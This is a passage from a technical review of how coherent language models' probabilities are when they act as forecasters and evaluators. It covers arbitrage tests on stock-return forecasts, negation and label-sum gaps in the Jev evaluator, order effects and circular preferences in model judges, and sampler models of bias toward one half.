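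The individual checks were much less dependable. Conditional probability strongly predicted accuracy on both sets of questions and with both metrics, but negation, the most familiar check, correlated with accuracy in opposite directions on the two sets. There were few forecasters, several were the same model with a different prompt, and the highest of ten correlations will be partly luck. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Their method of repairing inconsistent forecasts did not reliably improve accuracy.

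### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

When questions are written in ordinary language, it can be unclear whether two events are complements. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this by asking about numbers. They drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 stock-days. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

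Four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: the four single ranges, the six pairs and the four sets of three. The models gave each event a probability to four decimal places, in a separate session that shared no information with the others. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the arbitrage profit for the 14 answers together.

The mean profit was lowest for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B (0.002) and highest for Mistral Small 3.2 (0.199). The other thirteen models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell in between. These figures mean that, on an average stock-day, at least one of GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities would have to move by 0.2 percentage points to make its answers coherent, and at least one of Mistral's by 20 points. Even the smaller figure is about 40 times what rounding could produce. On 6 of the 100 stock-days,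 the profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.01 or more.

The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in arbitrage profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

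The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because nobody can predict a stock's next daily return very well. Most of the expected score therefore comes from the term p(1 − p), which no forecaster can reduce. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who stated the exact probability of all 14 events would still score about 0.205, though real returns cluster more tightly around zero, which allows slightly lower scores. An answer that is off by 0.20 adds 0.04 to its own expected score, but only 0.003 to an average over 14 answers. A model's answers to such questions can therefore be badly inconsistent with little effect on its measured accuracy.

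Some of the models may have seen data from the test period in training, which would make their Brier scores misleadingly good. This problem doesn't apply to GPT-OSS-120B, which was released ten days before the period began. It also doesn't undermine the coherence measure, because if a model had memorized the outcomes, its forecasts would allow no arbitrage profit.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for all their later experiments, partly because it had looked especially coherent in early trials. The results below on linked events and prompts therefore come from one unusually coherent model.

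### Linked events

In one experiment, the prompt showed two stocks. The researchers asked the model about the 14 events for each stock and the 16 combinations of a range for one stock with a range for the other. Including these combinations raised the mean arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the entire arbitrage profit for that model in the basic test.

Since extra questions alone can raise the profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, four of which asked about the four ranges for stock A. In a "linked" set, the other four combined one of A's ranges with each of the ranges for stock B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each combination used a different range of A, so no such sum applied. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. A similar comparison for one stock across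 two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

The linked sets contain one more equation that the model's answers can break, so the model did not necessarily answer the linked questions worse. It answered each question in its own session and couldn't tell which set the question would be put in.

### How the request changes the answers

Extra information in the prompt reduced incoherence in some cases and increased it in others. Incoherence fell when the prompt included the number of the past 60 returns that lay in each range. It rose sharply when the model had to count them itself and then adjust the proportions using its judgment. This is probably because the supplied counts give all 14 sessions the same coherent starting point, while counting and adjusting separately in each session can produce different results. Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline about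 it raised it a lot. The mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 when the target day was two, five or ten years away.

Irrelevant remarks had some of the largest effects. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of these notes made the answers significantly less coherent, including mentions of a morning coffee and of a phone battery at 70%. The worst were a statement of optimism about the stock and the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Such notes could increase the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

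An anchor might do this because the same note accompanied all 14 questions, including questions about complements. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 0.30 and its complement 0.70, and the note pulls each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which sum to 1.04, for a profit of 0.02. Evidence that raises the probability of an event must lower that of its complement by the same amount, so these answers would be incoherent even if a person's optimism were evidence about the stock.

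Averaging up to five runs reduced incoherence only modestly, since the model seldom changed its answers between runs. Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt also reduced incoherence, but pairing events that merely overlapped or excluded each other increased it. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the incoherence to about the size of rounding error.

This last result suggests that GPT-OSS-120B can work out how these events are related but doesn't do so when prompted with only one of them. A single long prompt may not be a general solution, though. The 14 events were a short list with an obvious structure, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that ordinary users are unlikely to ask for forecasts this way.

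### Contradictions about facts

A model can also be uncertain about facts that are already settled. Matta and colleagues developed a set of tests for this kind of confidence, the C1 metrics, three of which concern the probability rules. Take the question "Which country did the author of *Dracula* come from?" Answering it takes two steps, identifying Bram Stoker and knowing that Stoker came from Ireland. The tests are as follows:

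- The confidence the model has in its different possible answers should sum to 1.
- Its confidence in the full question should equal its confidence in the first step times its confidence in the second step given the first.
- It should be at least as confident when the question supplies Stoker's name as when it has to find the name itself.

The main experiments used one reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and up to 1,500 questions per test. The researchers compared three ways of measuring the model's confidence. In the first, the model wrote down a probability that its answer was correct. In the second, it judged the answer "True" or "False" while the researchers recorded the token probabilities. In the third, it answered the same question 16 times, and its confidence in an answer was the share of attempts that agreed with it.

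With the sampling readout, the model was less confident about the logically easier question 31% of the time. The rate was 4.9% with the readouts that nearly always gave values close to 1, but values that extreme pass the second and third tests automatically. The first test showed that the model often gave several different answers to a question and rated each as almost certain. As a result, its written probabilities missed the required sum of 1 by more than 5 on average. The sampling readout always passes this test because shares of the same 16 attempts must sum to 1.

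The 31% may be partly due to chance, because sixteen attempts give a noisy estimate. If the model's true rate of giving its most common answer were 75% for both questions, the estimate for the easier one would still come out lower about two times in five. Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't the explanation, because the gaps they measured widened with more attempts, but they were comparing paraphrases, not easier and harder questions.

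The test can also count coherent answers as violations, because it uses the model's confidence in its most frequent answer, right or wrong. A model that is sure, wrongly, that Mary Shelley wrote *Dracula* could be very confident in "England" for the full question and less confident about where Bram Stoker came from. A single probability distribution could produce both numbers, so some of the 31% may reflect mistakes about the first step rather than incoherence.

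Matta and colleagues also conclude that common ways of lowering calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their detailed results support a weaker conclusion, that better calibration does not guarantee better coherence. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its violations of the multiplication test by 41%, but hardly changed its sensitivity to paraphrase. In a larger Llama model, further training on human preferences lowered the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but made the multiplication violations 15% worse. These comparisons used 200 questions per task.

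### GPT-5 beside human judges

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of good coherence. The study repeated an experiment that Huang and colleagues ran with American participants shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win, including combinations such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". For each of 553 participants, Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the same questions in the role of someone with the same age, gender, education and home state.

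| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap from 1, Trump wins a state and Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Mean gap from 1, the four joint results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 100%. Extreme confidence doesn't explain this, since its average probabilities in Georgia were only about ten points apart. Knowledge of the 2020 results also doesn't seem to explain its lower error rates on combined events, because those rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", when the researchers asked about unnamed candidates in 2028.

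Still, GPT-5 broke one of the simplest rules of probability in nearly a fifth of its answers about "A and B", by rating the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts. Its errors were milder than people's. When people made this error, they rated the combination above both parts 37% of the time, compared with only 0.5% for GPT-5.

The two error rates for GPT-5 are almost equal, and the versions of GPT-5 that made more errors of one type also made more of the other, with a correlation of 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues infer a common mechanism, and the overlap rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), may explain it simply. Suppose GPT-5 gives A 0.60, B 0.10 and "A and B" 0.13, which is more than B alone. If it follows the rule, it must give "A or B" 0.57, which is less than A alone, so the same mistake is counted as both types of error.

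The experiment's design probably helped GPT-5 with complements. To imitate human memory, the researchers kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the prompt. The first six questions each asked about one candidate in one state, so when GPT-5 gave Biden's chance of winning Ohio, any answer it had already given about Trump in Ohio was still in the prompt. The single-state answers were no longer there by the time it reached most of the combinations. The researchers did not vary how many questions and answers they kept, so the effect of this choice is unknown.

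### Why the results differ

The best-supported factor in whether a model's forecasts are coherent is whether it can see its related answers. GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on pairs it could see together, but less coherent on combinations whose parts were no longer in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became almost coherent when all 14 questions appeared at once. Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately and found many violations. However, seeing the questions together can only help if the model recognizes how they are related. That relationship is easier to recognize for two candidates in one state than for the law of total probability, which Potash tested in October 2026 with probabilities that depend on something the model has to infer.

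The type of model also affects coherence, and it can change which rule is hardest to follow. *JevBench* (2026) tests small models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Their overall coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9, but none scored above 32.5 on questions paired with their negations, the relation on which GPT-5 did best. GPT-5 reasons before it answers. It also faced an easier version of the rule, because "Biden wins Ohio" states the complement of "Trump wins Ohio" without the word "not". Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off, and they mention that reasoning might improve coherence.

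The same model can appear much more or less coherent depending on the readout. In the same experiment, Qwen3.8-27B's mean negation gap was 0.293 with first-token probabilities and 0.122 with written ones. Matta and colleagues' rates of 31% and 4.9% also came from a single model. Neither pair of numbers shows which readout is closer to the probability the model would act on, so a claim that a model is coherent has to specify the readout.

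Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how violations are measured. o1-mini failed the threshold on more than half of its negation pairs. Near the middle of the probability scale, that threshold corresponds to an arbitrage profit of about 0.05, which is 25 times GPT-OSS-120B's average. GPT-5's 18.8% includes every case in which it gave a combination a higher probability than one of its parts, even by a single percentage point. Some of those cases would have passed on Paleka and colleagues' scale.

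The tasks also differed. Andrews and Sarkar supplied all the relevant data and used one template for every question, while Paleka and colleagues asked about world events in varied wording, with detailed conditions that a model could interpret differently each time. Paleka and colleagues also used models that were about two years older. No study has yet tested the same models on both kinds of question, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer models and how much from the more controlled task.

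## Are models used as evaluators incoherent about the same case?

The few direct tests of evaluators' probabilities found incoherence, even though an evaluator has an easier job than a forecaster in one respect, because its prompt usually contains both the text to judge and the definitions of the labels. Nearly all of these tests concern Jev, and none covers a frontier model that reasons before it answers.

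### Ten linked questions about 160 items

Li, He and Li ran the most thorough test in September 2026. They took 160 items from two public datasets. Each item has three possible labels, and exactly one applies. In 100 items, the model must judge whether one statement makes another definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it must judge whether passages from a biomedical study support a "yes" to a research question, support a "no", or leave the answer uncertain.

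The researchers asked three yes/no questions about each label. For "neutral", they asked whether the label is neutral, whether it is not neutral, and whether it is entailment or contradiction. In a tenth question, they asked which of the three labels applies. The ten answers contain twelve probabilities, because the last answer gives one for each label. If the answers are coherent, the probabilities of any two labels determine the other ten.

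Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model with public weights, answered each question in a separate request. The researchers took Qwen's first-token probabilities for all ten questions. They also had it write its probabilities as numbers for the statements about single labels and their negations.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, statement and negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
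| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Rejects both statement and negation (of 480 pairs) | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Accepts both (of 480 pairs) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Mean sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Nested checks broken by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | – |
| Mean gap, yes/no and multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.13 | – |

Qwen's first-token readout did worst. At a threshold of 0.5, it rejected both a statement and its negation on 196 of 480 pairs. Qwen's written numbers broke the negation rule less often than Jev's answers did, but the violations were much larger.

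Jev's probabilities for the three labels, each obtained with a separate question, summed to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Treating them as a distribution will therefore almost always overstate the total probability.

The nested checks test whether "neutral" gets a higher probability than "not entailment", which is incoherent because every neutral label is also a label other than entailment. Jev's probability for "neutral" was higher by more than 0.05 in about one check in twelve, and the probability from Qwen's first-token readout was in about one in seven.

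Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always sum to 1, but they differed from its yes/no probabilities for the same labels by 0.09 on average. Rescaling the three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 didn't reduce the difference, which was still 0.096. An engineer therefore can't convert yes/no probabilities into multiple-choice ones by normalizing them.

### Where the contradictions come from

If a model's probabilities are coherent, they average 1/3 over the three plain statements ("the label is X") and therefore 2/3 over their negations ("the label is not X"). An average that differs from these values shows which form of question produces the error.

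Most of Jev's bias is in its probabilities for plain statements, which averaged 0.380, or 0.047 too high. Its probabilities for negated statements were only 0.007 too high, so the word "not" contributes little. A negation pair includes one plain statement and a three-label sum includes three, so the excess is counted three times in the three-label sum, which is why that sum is off by 0.14. Jev's probabilities for the "either X or Y" questions were 0.043 too low. When the researchers paired these with the plain statements, the two biases nearly cancelled on average, although the sums of individual pairs still differed from 1 by 0.054.

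Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low for every form of question, by 0.095 for plain statements, 0.169 for negated ones and 0.232 for "either X or Y". On "entailment", its probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation, a total of 0.53 when the two should sum to 1.

Jev's contradictions were concentrated among statements to which it gave a probability near 0.5. Its mean negation gap was 0.142 when that probability was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. For Qwen's first-token readout, the corresponding gaps were 0.296 and 0.272, so its confident answers were almost as incoherent as its uncertain ones. If a pipeline sends uncertain cases to a person, those cases will include most of Jev's contradictions, but the same filter would do little to remove Qwen's.

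Jev's negation gap was still 0.064 when all ten questions were in one request. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B became almost coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their forecasting questions in one prompt. Jev writes no text in which it could work out how the questions relate, and it may answer each one as if the others weren't there. The researchers had also shuffled the questions and given them uninformative names.

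### Checking for other explanations

Random variation between runs explains little of the incoherence. Averaging Jev's answers over two runs lowered its gap only from 0.064 to 0.063. Qwen's first-token answers varied even less between runs, with a noise floor of 0.006 compared with a gap of 0.293.

To check whether Jev looked coherent only because it was confident, Li, He and Li selected the 253 pairs on which Jev's probability for the plain statement and the one from Qwen's first-token readout differed by at most 0.10. On these pairs, Jev's gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. The difference, 0.229, was the same as in the full sample.

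Double negatives were another possible cause. "Not contradiction" negates a label that is already negative, and a model might misread it. When the researchers removed the two labels of this kind, Jev's gap fell slightly to 0.057, but Qwen's rose to 0.385 because Qwen had been most coherent on those labels.

The readout matters much more. When Qwen writes its probabilities as numbers, about three quarters of Jev's advantage disappears, though Jev's mean gap is still smaller. Jev was also informative, since its most probable label matched the reference label on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout.

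The study has no paraphrase control. Other audits of Jev were published as code in the days after its release. One found a negation gap of 0.016 on topic classification, no larger than the effect of rewording a question. Li, He and Li cite that result and a larger audit, Jevify, which used 4,749 families of related questions. Jevify found a guaranteed betting loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open models without special tuning. Both their study and Jevify found Jev to be the more coherent kind of system, but the size of its gap clearly depends on the task.

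The comparison with a single 27-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning switched off, also says little about the best evaluators.

### Jev as a judge of other models' answers

The tasks in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, by Li, Miao and colleagues, are closer to what evaluators are normally used for. Jev chose the better of two responses, decided whether supplied evidence supports an answer, or checked whether a reply's final answer matches a reference. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its highest-rated label. When that confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model judges the item without seeing Jev's verdict.

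To set the threshold, the researchers run both judges on about 100 labelled items from the intended workload. They choose the lowest threshold at which, on a pessimistic estimate, the combined system is at most two percentage points less accurate than the stronger judge. On one set of 100 pairs, the measured loss at a threshold of 0.9 was exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3 points, so they raised the threshold to 0.95. In a live test on 570 new pairs, with thresholds set this way, the combined system escalated 74% of the pairs, matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2% and cost a quarter less.

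This rule requires the question's format to stay the same, but Jev's answers to different questions don't have to agree, because the rule relies on the answer to only one question. Li, Miao and colleagues tested the effect of format on 48 examples by asking Jev each two-label question as a multiple choice, as a separate yes/no question about each label, and as a two-level scale. The yes/no probabilities differed from the multiple-choice ones by 0.055 on average, and the two-level scale probabilities differed from the multiple-choice ones by 0.015. The sum of the two yes/no probabilities differed from 1 by 0.045, and one close verdict changed with the format.

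Even gaps this small can move a verdict across a threshold, so the researchers recommend tuning a threshold for one fixed format. They ran this audit on Jev alone, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 or the other fifteen judges in the study would compare.

They did test most of the judges on a simpler kind of consistency. The probability that response A is better than response B shouldn't depend on which one comes first in the prompt. Reversing the order changed Jev's verdict on 3.7% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preferences, and on 11.1% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions where one of the two answers is objectively correct. The rates for GPT-6 were 1.5% and 0.9%.

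Of Jev's 95 reversals, 92 occurred when its confidence was below 0.9, so the 0.9 threshold would have escalated them. This agrees with the finding that Jev's negation gaps shrink as its confidence grows. But Gemini 3.1 Pro made about half of its reversals at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and the threshold wouldn't escalate those.

One can also average Jev's probability that A is better over the two orders. If Jev gives A 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when A comes second, the average is 0.70, and B gets 0.30. This average is necessarily the same whichever answer comes first. Averaging raised Jev's accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7%, a gain barely distinguishable from chance.

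### True-or-false verdicts in fact-checking

Contradictions also appear when a model gives only a verdict. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested models on claims that combine facts with "not", "and" and "or". They built three datasets from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between pairs of entities. They call a model consistent if its verdict on a combined claim follows from its verdicts on the parts. For example, it should accept "A and B" exactly when it accepts each of A and B.

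The models often contradicted themselves. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats an example in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Fine-tuning on such claims improved consistency by 14% on average.

Newer models still make some of these errors. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded template-based statements in ways that shouldn't change the answer. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of propositional logic items but only 50% of items with nested negation, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Step-by-step reasoning helped with nested negation but introduced new errors with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

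An evaluator with coherent probabilities can still give logically inconsistent verdicts. Suppose it gives two independent claims a probability of 0.6 each, and therefore gives 0.36 to "both claims are true". At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts each claim but rejects their combination, which fails the test for "and". The test for "or" has the same problem. If each claim has a probability of 0.4, "at least one is true" has a probability of 0.64, so the evaluator rejects both claims but accepts that at least one is true.

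Negation is different because coherent probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 1, so they fall on opposite sides of 0.5 unless both are exactly 0.5. Accepting both, as Llama-2 did with the albatross, is therefore a sign of incoherence under any reading. Opposite verdicts don't prove coherence, because the underlying probabilities may still not sum to 1.

### Contradictory scores and circular preferences

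A larger literature studies evaluators that score or rank responses. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, looked for two kinds of contradiction. In one, a judge's scores for two responses don't match its choice when it compares them directly. In the other, its comparisons don't form a ranking, for instance because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

On a five-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o's on 28.0%. Some conflict is almost inevitable, because a pair counts as a conflict if the judge gives both responses 4 out of 5 and then prefers one, even though the scale may have been too coarse to show a small difference. Wang and colleagues therefore asked for scores out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This lowered the conflict rates to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B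 and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

For comparisons, they asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. At least one violation appeared in 15.2% of groups of five responses for Llama-3.1-70B and 24.3% for GPT-4o. In most violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A was preferred to C. A sensible judge can produce this pattern if it can't detect small differences, because two undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one.

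Adding the probabilities from both orders and choosing the most likely result cut the violations to 4.4% and 6.0%. Agreement with the reference preferences also rose, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. However, this measure counts every tie as wrong when the reference prefers one response, so even breaking those ties at random would have raised the score.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. The judges saw all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gave 30 verdicts per question. The instability score is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. The ordering score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The six answers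 to each question came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

| | Instability, easy | Ordering, easy | Instability, hard | Ordering, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 2.24 | 0.332 | 6.52 |

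Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the thirteen models, gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. The human figures aren't directly comparable, because different people judged the two orders of each pair, so those figures also include disagreement between people.

The two scores overlap heavily. If a pair's two verdicts conflict, at least one of them has to change before any ranking fits, so the ordering score is always at least 15 times the instability score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy set, that minimum is 1.08, and the ordering score is 1.09. Across all thirteen models and both sets, the minimum accounts for at least about nine tenths of the ordering score. The apparent failure to rank is therefore mostly sensitivity to the order of presentation. The ordering score may miss some circular preferences, though, because an unstable pair can be settled in whichever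 direction suits the ranking.

Feng and colleagues also found that GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones. They suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers. When a model first wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, instability fell by 16.1% and the ordering score by 11.0%. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

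In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, then counted the circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) for each article. When the judges compared how coherently each summary was written, 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a circle, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one. The share of articles with a circle reached 67% when Llama-3.1-70B judged fluency.

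Part of this contrast arises because each article's eight summaries form 56 groups of three, any of which could be circular. If 0.8% of groups were circular at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one circular group, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found for Llama. For Mistral Small, the same calculation predicts about 90% of articles, but only 50% had one, so its contradictions were concentrated in fewer articles. On its worst article, 30.4% of the groups were circular, more than the 25% expected from coin flips. These comparisons are rough because groups that share a pair of summaries aren't independent.

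Gupta and Kumar then tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few comparisons as possible. On the whole, the repaired rankings agreed with human rankings no better than rankings made by counting each summary's wins. There were so few circles that there was little to repair. They recommend using circles to find documents that need human review.

### Why a consistent ranking doesn't imply coherent probabilities

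Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.9 that answer A is better than B, 0.9 that B is better than C, and 0.6 that A is better than C. Every verdict fits the ranking A, B, C, so the ranking tests would not detect a problem. But the probability that A beats B and B beats C must be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Whenever both are true, A also beats C, so the evaluator's 0.6 is too low. The arbitrage profit against these three probabilities is 0.067.

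Ranking tests miss this incoherence because they record only which option the evaluator prefers. If an evaluator gives A a 0.95 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, it prefers A both times, so its instability score is zero even though its probability moved by 0.40. Numerical scores hide even more, because numbers can always be put in order and so can never produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

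Circular preferences can also come from coherent probabilities. Suppose an evaluator considers three rankings equally likely: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B in two of the three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The evaluator therefore gives each of these statements a probability of 2/3, and at a threshold of 0.5 its verdicts form a circle. All three probabilities come from one distribution, so no Dutch book exists against them. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of possible rankings.

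### Rubrics with nested or overlapping categories

For detailed grading, the most important case is a rubric with related categories, such as "contains an error" and "contains a numerical error". Few published tests examine this case on frontier evaluators. The closest are the nested checks on Jev and Qwen and Joy's test of classifiers that sort requests into broad domains and narrow intents, but neither uses a grading rubric.

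The scarcity is partly because rubric writers try to avoid related categories. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by a panel of five models, requires each rubric item to test exactly one aspect of a response and to be scored independently of the others. This makes the scores easier to add up, but it leaves researchers no logical relation to test, because any combination of verdicts on unrelated items is possible.

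In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected verdicts on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. They had three inexpensive language models judge both one criterion at a time and a whole rubric at once. They compared accuracy, cost and agreement between judges, but did not test whether the verdicts on one text fit together, although their data would have allowed a broader study of this. Agreement between judges may be a poor substitute for that test, because when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models made the same error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

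The closest work on rubrics tests whether a judge's verdict on one criterion changes when it also sees other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one whose verdict on a criterion never depends on the rest of the rubric. This is reasonable for unrelated criteria, but it can conflict with coherence for related ones. If a judge separately gives "contains an error" 0.30 and "contains a numerical error" 0.40, it has to change at least one answer to be coherent when it sees both, but a judge trained to ignore the other criteria would keep the contradiction.

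Ordinary grading scales make the missing test easy to run. On a five-point scale, anything that scores at least 4 also scores at least 3, so one could ask an evaluator for the probability of meeting each cutoff, in separate requests, and check that the probability never rises as the cutoff rises. Asking for a single score, or for one distribution over the five levels, can't reveal such a contradiction.

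## Why do the probabilities fail to fit together?

Random error, the simplest explanation, can't be the main cause in the two systems that researchers have checked most closely, because most of their error comes back each time someone asks the question. If a model's replies scattered evenly around coherent probabilities, a single set of replies would usually break some rule, but the average of many sets would break none. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging two runs barely changed Jev's negation gap.

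### A pull toward one half

Random mistakes can bias the average estimate even when they are equally likely in either direction. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who estimates an event's probability by counting remembered episodes. Each episode has a flag that records whether the event occurred, and the person misreads each flag with a small probability d. Suppose the event occurred in 10 of 100 episodes and d is 0.1. On average, the person misses one of the 10 real occurrences and wrongly counts nine of the other 90 episodes, so the average estimate is 0.18. In general, the average estimate of a probability P is (1 − 2d)P + d, which is closer to one half than P is.

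The biases cancel for an event and its complement, because one estimate rises by as much as the other falls. They don't cancel when someone splits an event into n mutually exclusive parts. Each estimate gains d and loses 2d times the probability being estimated. The losses for the parts add up to the loss for the whole, but the gains add up to nd for the parts and just d for the whole. The sum of the estimates for the parts therefore exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d on average.

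Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same averages from a judge who misreads nothing. This judge recalls or imagines N cases, finds that S of them are favourable, and reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β).

The number β represents a prior belief, as if the judge had already seen β favourable cases and β unfavourable ones. The adjustment is sensible when N is small, because after a single case the raw share of favourable cases can only be 0 or 1, and few events are impossible or certain. It makes the judge's reports less coherent, but more accurate on average if the prior is reasonable. The average report is (NP + β)/(N + 2β), which equals the noise model's average when d = β/(N + 2β).

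With N = 5 and β = 1, the average report is (5P + 1)/7. The average reports for an event and its complement sum to (5 + 2)/7 = 1. For three labels of which exactly one applies, they sum to (5 + 3)/7 = 8/7, or about 1.14. Jev's average sum in the ten-question test by Li and colleagues is also about 1.14. The table compares the two further.

| Average probability | Coherent | Sampler | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
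| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.380 |
| "The label is either Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.674 |
| Sum over the three labels | 1 | 1.143 | 1.141 |
| "X" plus "not X" | 1 | 1 | 1.054 |

The match on single labels and their sum is weak evidence, since one can choose N and β to produce it. The "either Y or Z" row is a real test, because the prediction is fixed once N and β are chosen, and Jev comes within 0.005 of it. But the sampler doesn't explain why Jev's averages for "not X" and "either Y or Z" differ by 0.05, since the two are the same event and the sampler gives them the same average.

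Jev's individual answers fit the small-sample explanation less well than its averages do. A sampler with this much pull toward one half can't give an answer below 1/7 or above 6/7, however many samples it draws, but Jev's answers run from 0.01 to 0.99. With five samples, two runs on an event with an even chance would differ by 0.18 on average, but Jev's repeated answers differed by 0.012. If Jev does pull its answers toward one half, a small sample isn't the reason.

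The sampler cannot explain Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities. Their three-label sum averages 0.71, but the sampler predicts a sum of at least 1 for any choice of N and β.

The sampler and the noise model both fit older language models best. In the tests by Zhu and Griffiths, the errors grew with the number of extra positive terms in an expression, as both predict. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler because of how language models learn. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word of a text is equivalent to inferring the hidden process that produced it, which resembles updating a prior. One assumption is that the order of the observations doesn't matter, and they concede that this may not hold for words. Their data also can't distinguish the sampler from the noise model, so the link to training remains a conjecture.

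If longer reasoning meant more samples, it should make a model's answers more coherent. Potash found no such relation in seven recent models. The two most coherent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. But reasoning tokens may have little to do with what psychologists mean by samples.

GPT-5 shows almost no pull. Its probabilities for the four joint results in two states missed 1 by only 0.001 on average, where the sampler with N = 5 and β = 1 would overshoot by 0.29. It still rated "A and B" above A or B in nearly a fifth of cases. The sampler can explain such errors if the judge draws fewer samples for combined events, which pulls them harder toward one half, but then the four joint results should sum to well over 1. (GPT-5 could see its seven latest answers, which may have helped it keep the sums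 right.)

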